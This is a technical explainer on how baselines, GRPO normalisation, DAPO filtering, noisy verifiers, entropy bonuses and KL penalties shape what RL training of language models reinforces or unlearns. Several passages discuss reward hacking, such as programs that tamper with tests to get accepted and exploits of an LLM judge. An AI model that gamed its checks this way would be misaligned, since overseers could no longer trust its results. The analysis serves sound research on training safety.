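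The average stays positive only because of rare, large corrections. When the better arm's probability has fallen to 0.1%, drawing it would raise L by 2,000 times the step size, but a run that never draws it again doesn't get that correction.

Chung and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that, with any fixed negative baseline and any fixed positive step size, the policy has a nonzero chance of choosing the zero-reward arm forever. With a baseline of 0, this cannot happen in the same bandit. Drawing the zero-reward arm leaves the policy unchanged and drawing the better arm improves it, so the better arm never loses probability. With a baseline between 0 and 1, drawing either arm improves the policy.

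Researchers usually justify baselines as a way to reduce variance, the random scatter of updates around their average. The baseline that reduces variance most is an average of the rewards that gives more weight to responses with larger gradients. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) simplifies this baseline for language models by assuming that the squared size of a response's gradient is proportional to the response's length, so longer responses count for more.

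Chung and colleagues show that the baseline with the least variance is not always the best choice. Their counterexample has three arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy starts with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%, so it rarely draws the best arm. The minimum-variance baseline can fall below 0.7, and drawing the second arm then makes that arm more likely. In simulations with the natural gradient, some runs became stuck on the second arm.

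In the runs they plotted, raising the baseline by 0.5 prevented this but lowering it by 0.5 did not, even though both changes increase the variance by the same amount. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 provably leads to the best arm with probability one, because every draw then raises that arm's probability.

Subtracting 0.7 from every reward and from the baseline leaves all of these updates unchanged and makes the rewards 0.3, 0 and −0.7. The arm that traps the policy now has zero reward. Penalising the worst answer has pulled the baseline below zero, so sampling a mediocre answer with a reward of 0 makes that answer more likely.

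These permanent failures depend on the natural gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the arm drawn. For the ordinary gradient, Chung and colleagues prove that the probability of choosing the better of two arms converges to one whatever the baseline. They still saw runs with a negative baseline in which the policy stayed close to always choosing the wrong arm for a long time. Smaller step sizes weakened this effect, and starting with a policy that strongly favoured the wrong arm made it worse.

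They also tested an agent that had to cross a grid of four rooms, passing goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 to reach one worth 1. With the natural gradient, the agent's choices became more predictable sooner when the baseline was lower. With the lowest baseline, it learned a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. With the ordinary gradient, the same changes to the baseline made little difference. In a follow-up with rescaled changes, higher baselines produced more varied behaviour but lower returns. The advice to prefer a high baseline is therefore less well supported outside bandits.

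The direction of the effect can also depend on which version of the model produced the samples. A baseline leaves the average update unchanged only if the responses come from the current policy. Trainers often reuse responses from an older version of the model, which is called off-policy training. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that a baseline does change the average update in its off-policy method, which clips the weights given to old samples. A negative baseline there works against raising a response's probability far above its level in the older model, and a positive one makes the policy more deterministic. Both effects are the opposite of what Chung and colleagues found.

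### Why the average reward works as a baseline

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, states that the baseline in practice is usually a learned value function. This model predicts the average reward from the current state, or from the prompt for a chat model. If no reward is negative, an accurate value function never predicts a negative number, so a response with zero reward never receives a positive advantage.

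*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) explains why such a baseline keeps the policy from committing too early. It uses the committal rate, which measures how fast the combined probability of all other responses would shrink if the policy drew the same response at every step. The rate is the largest exponent k for which that probability shrinks at least as fast as 1/tᵏ, where t is the number of steps.

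A rate of 1 is the boundary between getting stuck and recovering. The chance of drawing the same response at every step is the product of its probabilities at each step. If the other responses have a combined probability of 1/t² at step t, the product from the second step onwards is one half, so the policy may never try any of them. If their combined probability is 1/t, the product from the second step to step N is 1/N, which tends to zero, so the policy is certain to try another response eventually.

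Mei, Chung and colleagues find that the natural gradient has an infinite committal rate when rewards are positive and there is no baseline. Each time a response is drawn, its logit rises by a fixed amount, and the probability left for other responses shrinks exponentially. Subtracting the average reward lowers the rate to 1, because a dominant response's advantage is then close to zero. For example, if a response with a probability of 99% earns 0.5 and its alternative earns 0, the first response's advantage is 0.5 without a baseline and 0.005 with one.

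That analysis requires rewards above zero. Without a baseline, a behaviour that earns exactly 0 gains nothing from its own samples, but one that earns 0.1 gains a little every time the model produces it. In that case, a scoring program that gives a harmful answer 0.1 for good formatting reinforces the answer, which a score of 0 would not do.

Mei, Chung and colleagues prove that the natural gradient with the average reward as baseline reaches the best policy with probability one, given suitable step sizes. They attribute the improvement to less aggressive updates. Reduced variance cannot explain it, since the variance in their setting is unbounded with or without the baseline.

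The guarantee places no useful limit on the waiting time. In one simulation with 20 possible actions, the best action earned 0.97 on average and the second best 0.95, and individual rewards were very noisy. The policy started with 88% probability on the second best action and stayed close to it for about 8 million updates before moving to the best. The proof also assumes that the baseline is the true average reward, which a real value function has to estimate.

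### When every response earns the same penalty

A learned baseline also limits what a penalty can do. Suppose the chat model answers the locked-door question with working instructions every time, in various wordings, and the trainers give every answer −1. If the baseline starts at 0 and moves a fraction β of the way towards the latest reward after each sample, the advantage after n samples is

−1 − b = −(1 − β)ⁿ

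With β at 0.1, the advantage shrinks from −1 to −0.35 after 10 samples and to less than 0.01 in size after 44. By then the baseline is almost −1, so the penalty has almost no effect.

The early updates do not unlearn the behaviour either. Each one lowers the probability of the wording just used and raises the probability of other wordings, which also contain instructions. Since every wording earns the same reward, these changes cancel on average, as they would if that reward were −100 instead of zero.

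If the model refuses once in 1,000 times, and a refusal earns 0 while a harmful sample earns −1, the penalty can make refusals more likely. With a baseline of 0, each harmful sample has an advantage of −1 and lowers the harmful logit by 0.001 per unit of step size. Once the baseline has fallen to the average reward of −0.999, the advantage is −0.001 and the effect is a thousand times smaller. The occasional refusals, each with an advantage of 0.999, then produce almost all of the update.

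Rescoring answers from 0 and 1 to −1 and 0 therefore pushes harmful samples down harder only until the baseline adjusts to the new scores. The extra push would last only if the baseline stayed above the penalty.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) reports a failed attempt that fits this account. The researchers sampled responses likely to have low rewards and applied REINFORCE to them, with their average reward as the baseline. The model quickly learned to produce low-reward text, though not the lowest. A bad answer has a positive advantage when it is compared only with worse ones. A higher baseline helped because it gave more of the bad answers a negative advantage. The researchers chose instead to lower the probability of the sampled responses directly, which they considered simpler and about as effective.

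The auction experiments in *Zero Collapse* show that a baseline can only partly compensate for a lack of winning bids. A policy that always bids too low wins nothing and earns zero on every attempt. At one learning rate, a learned baseline made REINFORCE fall into this state much less often, because the policy was still making some winning bids to compare with the losing ones. At a rate ten times higher, some runs failed even with the baseline, which offers no systematic way to recover once winning bids have almost disappeared.

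### Giving each response its own baseline

The usual baseline depends on the prompt but not on the response. Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, proposed the action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), which instead subtracts the model's learned prediction of the reward for the particular response it gave. With a single decision, the advantage becomes r(a) − q(a), where q(a) is the predicted reward for response a.

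One example is a model that completes "We had a" with either "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. With the standard advantage, updates keep raising the probability of "wedding" until it approaches one. Under ACTDE, each completion stops producing updates once the prediction for it matches its reward. "Wedding" gains 1 logit in total and "party" gains 0.5, so if they start equally likely, they end at about 62% and 38%.

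Under this rule, a reward of zero would do nothing. If the predictions start at 0, a harmful answer that earns 0 always has an advantage of 0, and the rewarded refusal can gain no more than 1 logit. Starting from 60% harmful answers, 30% refusals and 10% other answers, rewards of (0, 1, 0) would leave the harmful answer at about 40% however long training lasted. Changing the harmful answer's reward to −1 would bring it down to about 19% and no further.

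Einhorn tested the idea on a small transformer playing the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Trained with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, the model quickly learned the best strategy, alternating between cooperation and betrayal. With ACTDE, it kept a mixture of strategies, but the results varied between trials and were sensitive to implementation details. The policy may have been drifting slowly towards choosing at random.

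Commenters disputed the diagnosis. One argued that a model settles on one answer because it explores too little, and that the swings in the value estimate in Turner's example came from a learning rate of 1. Turner replied that ACTDE converges even with a constant learning rate. Another commenter objected that some choices call for complete convergence, such as the choice between saving a life, worth +10, and murder, worth −10. With equal starting probabilities and the same step size, ACTDE would leave the chance of murder at about two in a billion. If the rewards were +1 and −1, that chance would be 12%.

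## Theory of group comparison and advantage normalisation

GRPO replaces the learned baseline with a comparison among answers to the same prompt. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it for a mathematics model and, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also used it to train its R1 reasoning models. For each prompt, the algorithm

1. samples a group of G responses, often 8 or 16,
2. gives each response a reward,
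3. subtracts the group's mean reward,
4. divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how widely they spread around the mean, and
5. uses the result as the advantage of every token in that response.

As a formula, response i has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/σ

where m is the group mean and σ the standard deviation.

The group mean includes the response's own reward, which seems to break Williams's condition that a baseline must not depend on the response it is applied to. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this is harmless. Subtracting the mean reward of the other responses, as RLOO (leave-one-out) does, meets the condition, and subtracting the group mean gives the same result multiplied by (G − 1)/G.

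### Advantages for rewards of 0 and 1

Let p be the fraction of responses in the group that earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is p, and the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Dividing by its square root gives

A = (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = +√((1 − p)/p) for a success

A = −p/√(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p)) for a zero

| Successes in a group of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each zero |
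|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A response with zero reward has a negative advantage in any group with mixed rewards, and no effect when all responses in the group receive the same reward. Training pushes hardest against each zero-reward response when such responses are rare in the group.

Despite these large advantages, a lopsided group is not the most influential. Bay and Yearick prove that, with two reward levels, the group's whole update equals σ times the difference between two average directions, one favouring the successes and the other the failures. For a group of eight, σ is 0.5 when the group splits evenly and 0.33 when it splits seven to one.

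### Why the size of a penalty disappears

Suppose every success earns h and every failure earns a lower reward l. The mean is l + p(h − l), and the standard deviation is (h − l)√(p(1 − p)), so h − l cancels from the advantages. If successes score 1, a group with two successes and six failures has advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 whether failures score 0, −1 or −10. Most implementations add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the advantages differ negligibly between these cases.

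*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents this scale invariance as a benefit because it makes prompts with different reward ranges comparable. The invariance also means that trainers cannot speed up unlearning by making a penalty harsher when it is the only one. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that scores correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1. Since DAPO keeps the division by σ, scoring wrong answers 0 instead would produce the same advantages.

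DAPO also subtracts up to 1 point from responses that are too long. This changes the advantages because it creates more reward levels within a group.

### A penalty as a third reward level

Suppose a model has to free up space on a full server. A correct answer deletes temporary files, an honest failure frees too little space, and a harmful answer deletes the backups. A group of eight answers contains two correct answers, three honest failures and three harmful answers. Correct answers earn 1 and honest failures earn 0.

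| Reward for harmful answers | Group mean | Advantage: correct | Advantage: harmful | Advantage: honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| −0.5 | 0.06 | +1.61 | −0.96 | −0.11 |
| −1 | −0.125 | +1.44 | −1.12 | +0.16 |
| −10 | −3.5 | +0.89 | −1.29 | +0.69 |

With a reward of 0, deleting the backups gets the same reward as failing honestly. A penalty of −1 nearly doubles the push against the harmful answers, but it also pulls the group mean below zero, so training slightly reinforces the honest failures. In this group, the mean falls below zero with any penalty larger than two thirds of a point.

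The reinforcement raises both the logits and the probability of honest failures. If the group's proportions match the policy's probabilities and each kind of answer has a single logit, the probability of an honest failure falls at a rate of 0.061 without the penalty and rises at a rate of 0.039 with it.

Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 barely increases the push against harmful answers, because their advantage cannot fall below −1.29 while they make up three of the eight answers. The larger penalty mainly shrinks the difference in advantage between correct answers and honest failures, which both approach +0.77 as the penalty grows.

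Suppose that the group contains four harmful answers and four honest failures. If all eight earn 0, the group is tied and produces no update. A penalty of −1 on the harmful answers gives them an advantage of −1 and the honest failures an advantage of +1. A penalty of −0.1 or −100 would produce the same advantages. The honest failures are now the best answers in the group, so they are reinforced as strongly as correct answers would be in an evenly split group. If all eight answers are harmful, the penalty has no effect.

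### Dropping the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", which subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. For the group with two correct answers, the advantages of the correct, harmful and honest answers become:

- +0.75, −0.25 and −0.25 when harmful answers earn 0
- +1.125, −0.875 and +0.125 when they earn −1
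- +4.5, −6.5 and +3.5 when they earn −10

The advantages have the same signs as before, so the honest failures still gain under a penalty of −1. The size of the penalty matters again, even with only two reward levels, because changing all failures from 0 to −1 doubles every advantage in the group, including those of the successes. The prompt then has more weight relative to others. If trainers make the same change on every prompt, much of this effect may disappear, because common optimisers such as AdamW rescale each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients.

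*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* drops the division because of what it calls a difficulty bias. Dividing by a small σ gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves. In Bay and Yearick's terms, the update is proportional to σ under GRPO and to σ² under Dr. GRPO, so a group split seven to one has 66% of the influence of an evenly split group under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO.

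Dividing by the standard deviation helps against an established habit. With two responses and very large groups, it changes the factor p(1 − p) in the logit update to its square root. Reducing the probability of a harmful response from 99% to 50% then takes about 10 units of step size, compared with 54 under the ordinary gradient with a reward gap of 1. Starting from 99.9%, it takes about 32 units instead of 506.

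Most of this benefit disappears with groups of practical size. When 99.9% of answers are harmful, about 99.2% of groups of eight contain only harmful answers and produce no update under either method. If the model does produce one good answer in a group, GRPO's update is about three times as large as Dr. GRPO's.

Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by response length. That division makes the push against each token in a 2,000-token wrong answer a quarter as strong as in a 500-token one, so a model can weaken the push by making its wrong answers longer. In experiments with a small Qwen model, wrong answers were substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO than under GRPO.

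### Filtering out tied groups

Ties are common. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates.

DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. In its main experiment, adding this filter raised the score on a mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. The filter avoids training steps that would contain little information, but it does not penalise a behaviour when every sample in the group scores zero. If the model gives a harmful answer in all eight samples and each scores zero, DAPO skips the prompt. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO for tending to discard hard problems in the same way, and proposes drawing more samples for them instead.

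How trainers define a tie matters once they add a penalty. DAPO's published formula requires each group to contain at least one correct and one incorrect answer, so it would discard the group of four harmful answers and four honest failures even if the harmful ones earned −1. A filter that checked whether the rewards differed would keep the group, and the penalty would take effect.

According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), when success is rare, filtering out tied groups amplifies the average advantage of wrong answers far more than that of correct ones. Most wrong answers are in tied groups, where their advantage is zero, so filtering leaves only those with a negative advantage. The paper concludes that the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it has sampled more than to repeat the correct ones. But the advantages within each remaining group still sum to zero, so filtering does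 not change the balance within a group between discouraging wrong answers and reinforcing correct ones.

Division by the standard deviation remained common in published research in 2026. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses it with rewards of 0 and 1, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) keeps it while dropping the KL penalty. *What Broke & Why* presents Dr. GRPO, DAPO and RLOO as fixes for different weaknesses of GRPO, without treating any of them as a universal replacement. The companies with the largest models may use methods that differ from the published ones.

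### Noisy verifiers and the total probability of bad answers

A program that checks answers, called a verifier, makes mistakes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask when those mistakes only slow learning and when they reverse it. They divide the possible answers to a prompt into good and bad ones. The verifier accepts a good answer with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and a bad one with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). Accepted answers earn 1 and rejected ones earn 0, so the reward gap between good and bad answers is

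J = TPR − FPR

For small steps and large groups, the total probability B of all bad answers changes at the rate

dB/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [B(1 − B)]² × C

Here η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. C depends on how evenly probability is spread within the good and bad answers. Because C is always positive, the bad total falls if J is positive, stays the same on average if J is zero, and grows if J is negative. A single group can still move the policy when J is zero, because its rewards differ by chance.

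The result applies to the total probability of bad answers. The probability of a single bad answer can change differently, as it did for the rarer of two unrewarded responses under the ordinary gradient. Rad and colleagues find the same pattern under GRPO. When J is positive, the total probability of bad answers falls but is spread more evenly among them, so a rare bad answer's share of that total grows.

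The formula also assumes that the verifier makes errors at the same rate on every wrong answer. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct programs, 10% of ordinary wrong ones and every program that tampers with the tests. If tampering makes up 1% of wrong answers, J is about 0.79, yet tampering has the highest average reward and would eventually dominate the policy's outputs.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems with groups of eight and no KL penalty. They randomly flipped some of the test results and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

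| J | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction around zero agrees with the theory. The near-total collapse at −0.1 is surprisingly large compared with the modest gains at 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that some of the asymmetry may come from overlong answers, which the software cut off and scored as zero.

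They also predict that noise with a positive J slows learning without changing where it ends. The runs stopped after 1,410 updates, too early to confirm this. The formula for B fits the two rows with J at 0.3 better than the paper's own explanation does. At the starting accuracy, the verifier that accepts no bad answers produces rewards with a smaller σ, so its update for the same J is more than twice as large in the large-group limit. The paper instead cites rates of convergence late in training, but those rates favour the verifier that never rejects good answers, which did worse.

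### Answers missing from the group

A harmful answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 92% of groups of eight sampled answers. An update from such a group can still change the harmful answer's probability.

Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, their effects on the logit of an answer missing from the group cancel exactly if each answer has its own logit. The missing answer's probability changes only because other logits move. Suppose the chat model answers the locked-door question with a refusal 9% of the time, a general answer 90% of the time and working instructions 1% of the time. A group contains one refusal with reward 1 and seven general answers with reward 0. With a step size of 1, the refusal's logit rises by 0.33 and the general answer's logit falls by 0.33. The probability of working instructions rises from 1% to 1.28%, because they gain some of the probability that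 the general answer loses.

If refusals start at 90% and general answers at 9%, and the group contains seven refusals and one general answer, the logits move by the same amounts. The probability of the instructions now falls to 0.75%, because the answer that gains, refusal, is already common.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, study this problem for rare correct answers. Let μ be the probability of any correct answer and τ that of a rare correct kind. The probability that a group of N responses is mixed but contains none of the rare kind is

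(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

The first term is the chance of missing the rare kind, and the other two subtract the cases where the answers are all correct or all wrong. With μ at 50% and τ at 2%, the resulting probability is 48% for groups of two, 84% for groups of eight and 52% for groups of 32. The risk is greatest at intermediate sizes because the answers in small groups often all receive the same reward, while large groups usually include the rare answer.

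Training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics produced a similar pattern. Plyusov and colleagues measured the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts, which gives a model credit for keeping unusual solutions. The share was 75.0% after training with groups of two, 64.1% with groups of eight and 70.1% with groups of 32.

The proposed remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies all of a group's advantages by (1 − s)ᵞ, where s is the group's fraction of correct answers and γ is usually 0.5. This weakens updates from prompts that the model already solves well. With groups of eight, the share rose from 64.1% to 70.3%, and first-attempt accuracy rose from 37.3% to 38.6%. Much of the gain in the share may come from smaller updates, since ordinary GRPO with a lower learning rate reached 69.2%. F-GRPO's lead over this lower-rate GRPO was clearer on tasks unlike the training data, at 63.3% to 57.9%.

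The same weighting would also protect rare harmful answers. In a group with seven correct answers and one harmful answer scored 0, ordinary GRPO gives the harmful one an advantage of −2.65. F-GRPO shrinks this to −0.94 with γ at 0.5 and to −0.33 with γ at 1.

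## Theory of entropy bonuses and KL penalties: forces that act without any reward

When all sampled responses get the same reward, the rewards give the update no direction. Response probabilities can still change, because many training objectives contain other terms. An entropy bonus favours policies that spread their probability over many responses. A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Neither term depends on whether a response is harmful.

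### The entropy gradient

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

It is zero when one response is certain and highest when all responses are equally likely. An entropy bonus adds τH to the average reward, where τ is the bonus weight. This works like paying each response an extra reward of −τ ln p, which is large for rare responses and small for common ones. The average of −ln p is H itself, so putting −ln p in place of the reward in the exact gradient gives

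∂H/∂zᵢ = −pᵢ(ln pᵢ + H)

The chat model starts with probabilities of 60% for harmful instructions, 30% for refusals and 10% for general talk, which gives an entropy of 0.898. If every reward is zero, the entropy bonus changes the three logits by −0.232, +0.092 and +0.140 times the bonus weight. The probabilities change by −0.081, +0.057 and +0.024 times the bonus weight, so the harmful instructions become less likely even though no other answer earns more reward.

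The bonus would also weaken a good habit. If the model refused 60% of the time and gave instructions 10% of the time, the instructions would gain the 0.140. At these probabilities, the bonus raises the logit of any response with a probability below about 41% and lowers the logit of any response above that.

The bonus is also weak against a habit that is almost certain. With two responses, it adds τL to the reward gap, where τ is the bonus weight and L is the log-odds of the harmful response. At a probability of 99.9%, L is 6.9, so a weight of 0.01 adds only 0.07. If both responses earn the same reward, the harmful one would then lose log-odds about one fourteenth as fast as it would with a reward gap of 1. Once its probability falls below 50%, L is negative and the bonus starts to push that probability back up.

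### Where an entropy bonus settles

Training settles when no response is better than average after counting the bonus. The quantity rᵢ − τ ln pᵢ then has the same value for every response, which means that

pᵢ ∝ exp(rᵢ/τ)

If all the rewards are zero, the three responses each end up with a probability of one third. If the refusal earns 1 and τ is 0.1, the refusal ends up about 22,000 times as likely as the instructions, which have a probability of 0.005%. If τ is 1 instead, the instructions have a probability of 21%.

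Mei and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, the entropy bonus speeds up convergence. The gap to the best combined score of reward and entropy shrinks exponentially with the number of updates t, whereas without the bonus the gap to the best average reward shrinks as 1/t. The guaranteed exponential rate is proportional to the bonus weight and to a lower bound on the response probabilities during training, so a model that starts near certainty may still change slowly.

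The faster route leads to a compromise between reward and entropy, which is not the policy with the highest reward. Mei and colleagues suggest using the bonus first and then switching it off. The length of the first stage grows with e^(1/τ), which is about 22,000 when τ is 0.1. They also consider shrinking the weight gradually, but have only partial results for this.

### The pull of the reference model

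A KL penalty with weight β subtracts

β Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ)

from the average reward, where qⱼ is the probability that the reference model gives to response j. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) treats this penalty as an entropy bonus combined with an extra reward of β ln q for each response. The extra reward favours whatever the reference model already does. Training now settles when rᵢ + β ln qᵢ − β ln pᵢ is equal for all responses, so

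pᵢ ∝ qᵢ exp(rᵢ/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result by maximising the objective under the condition that the probabilities sum to one. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another gives their odds:

pᵢ/pⱼ = (qᵢ/qⱼ) × exp((rᵢ − rⱼ)/β)

If two responses both earn zero, the exponential equals 1 and their relative odds stay the same as under the reference policy, whatever the KL weight. With a weight of 0.1, a penalty of 0.5 lowers a response's odds relative to an unpenalised one by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and a reward of 1 raises a response's odds relative to an unrewarded one by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

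The table shows the probabilities the chat model settles at with each term at a weight of 0.1. The reference model for the KL penalty has the original probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Rewards (harmful, good, other) | With an entropy bonus | With a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.005%, 99.99%, 0.005% | 0.009%, 99.99%, 0.002% |
| (−0.5, 0, 0) | 0.3%, 49.8%, 49.8% | 1.0%, 74.3%, 24.8% |
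| (0, −0.5, −0.5) | 98.7%, 0.7%, 0.7% | 99.6%, 0.3%, 0.1% |

The harmful answer gets zero reward in three of the four rows, and its final share in those rows ranges from almost nothing to almost everything. No finite reward removes the answer completely, because the formula gives every response that the reference model can produce a probability above zero.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out how small the KL weight must be when successes earn 1 and failures 0. Let A be the reference model's success rate and μ the desired one. Then

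1/β = ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln((1 − A)/A)

To reach 90% success, the KL weight has to be 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. For the locked-door prompt, where only the refusal counts as a success and A is 30%, reaching 99.9% requires a weight of about 0.13. A habit can therefore disappear from one model and persist in another trained with the same KL weight.

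### What happens in a tie

Training usually starts from the reference model, where the KL pull is zero. If all rewards are equal from the start, the harmful answer stays at 60%. The pull matters when earlier training has moved the policy away from the reference and the rewards then become equal across responses.

Suppose training has reduced the instructions to 1%, the reference model still gives them 60% of the time, and a new scoring program gives every response zero. Rad and colleagues model the KL pull on the log-odds ℓ of all bad answers together as

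dℓ/dt = −β(ℓ − ℓ_ref)

where ℓ_ref is the reference model's log-odds. At a KL weight of 0.1, the instructions return to 10% after about 6.5 units of step size and to 30% after about 14. Nothing has rewarded them in the meantime.

Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026) obtain the matching result for discrete natural-gradient updates in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* The distance between the current logits and their settled values is multiplied by 1 − ηβ at each update, where η is the step size. If ηβ is 0.01, half of the change from earlier training is gone after 69 tied updates. Under the ordinary gradient, the logits in this example initially move back about 50 times more slowly, because a response with 1% probability has little influence on the average update.

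A weaker KL penalty slows the return without changing where it ends. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) studies this property as a cause of lost variety among correct answers. If two correct answers earn the same reward, training towards the settled distribution leaves the more common one as dominant as it was in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore raise the reward of good but rare answers. They do not test harmful tendencies, but the odds formula also implies that a harmful answer keeps any advantage it had in the reference model over a harmless one that passes the same checks.

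The pull toward the reference model is useful when that model lacks the unwanted tendency. If an exploit of the scoring program has a reference probability of 0.01% and earns 0.5 more reward than honest answers, a KL weight of 0.1 limits the exploit to about 1.5% of answers. With a weight of 0.01, the model would use the exploit almost every time.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saw a similar contrast when they trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics with another language model as judge. Its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% after training without a KL penalty but rose to 55.5% with one. When a fixed rule checked the answers, their smaller model reached 52.1% without the penalty and 44.2% with it. Their method, which penalises large gradients instead, did better than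 the KL penalty in both settings.

### Changing the reference model

If the reference model has the tendency, trainers can fine-tune it to behave differently before reinforcement learning starts. In the example, lowering the probability of the instructions from 60% to 1% in the reference model divides their odds by about 148, as would a reward penalty of 0.5 at a KL weight of 0.1. If the scoring program failed to recognise the harmful answer, the penalty would have no effect, but the new reference model would still favour refusals.

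Another option is to periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) does this because the KL term can dominate the loss as training progresses, leaving the policy almost unable to change. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also updates its reference periodically.

After a reset, the KL term no longer undoes earlier progress. If the instructions have fallen to 1% when the reset happens, the KL term pulls them towards 1% instead of 60% during later ties. But a reset during a period of reward hacking would preserve the exploit in the same way.

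According to Ackermann and colleagues, training to the optimum i times, with the reference policy reset to the current policy after each round, gives the same optimal policy as one round with the KL weight divided by i. Two responses whose rewards were equal throughout would therefore keep their original odds relative to each other.

In practice, resets do more than weaken the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and measured how often a separate reward model rated the result above a reference summary. Resets raised the rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter model, and no fixed KL weight matched this. They attribute the difference to long training between resets, which tends to settle where the reward model is more accurate. One of the four models did not benefit, scoring 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without.

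### When the software computes a different penalty

These settled distributions rest on the assumption that training follows the exact gradient of the KL penalty. Computing the penalty exactly would require summing over every possible response, so trainers estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result depends on where the estimate enters the algorithm.

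Subtracting β ln(p/q) from each sampled response's reward gives the correct average gradient. But adding the same quantity directly to the loss gives an average gradient of zero, so the penalty does not systematically pull the policy towards the reference model.

GRPO usually adds a different estimate to the loss:

q/p − 1 − ln(q/p)

The estimator's average value equals the KL divergence, but its average gradient differs from the gradient of the KL penalty. For a single decision, the formula that Shah and colleagues derive simplifies to a change of β(qᵢ − pᵢ) in each logit, where pᵢ is the response's probability under the current policy and qᵢ is its probability under the reference policy. This pull toward the reference remains strong when a response becomes rare, whereas the pull from the exact KL penalty contains the factor pᵢ and fades.

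With rewards of (0, 1, 0), a KL weight of 0.1 and no division by the standard deviation, the harmful answer settles at 5.8% under this update, compared with 0.009% under the exact penalty. Lowering the KL weight to 0.001 still leaves it at about 0.06%. With the weight back at 0.1, a reward of −0.5 for the harmful answer and zero for the others, it settles at 11% under this update and 1% under the exact penalty. Unrewarded responses still have the same odds relative to one another as under the reference policy, but a reward gap no longer lowers the harmful answer's share exponentially.

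Shah and colleagues compared these versions by training models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Training was stable with GRPO's version but unstable at several penalty weights with the version whose pull averages to zero. Putting the log-ratio in the reward was also stable and gave better results, both on mathematics and on other subjects.

A real network may also be unable to represent the settled distribution. Dymetman demonstrates this with a tiny model that generates three-digit sequences and succeeds when the first and last digits match. The model generates each digit from only the previous one, so it cannot reproduce the reference odds among all nine successful sequences. With a KL weight of 0.1, it put 97% of its probability on 0, 0, 0, because repeating one digit is an easy way to succeed.

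### Entropy and KL settings in language-model training

Language models usually receive the entropy bonus at each token. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, this causes a problem that doesn't appear in the three-response example. If one token earns a reward 1 higher than all the others and the bonus weight is 0.1, that token's probability settles at only 13%, because the small probabilities of the others add up. At a weight of 0.05, it settles at 99.97%. Most tokens affect the final reward by much less than 1, so the bonus goes from harmless to ruinous at smaller weights than these.

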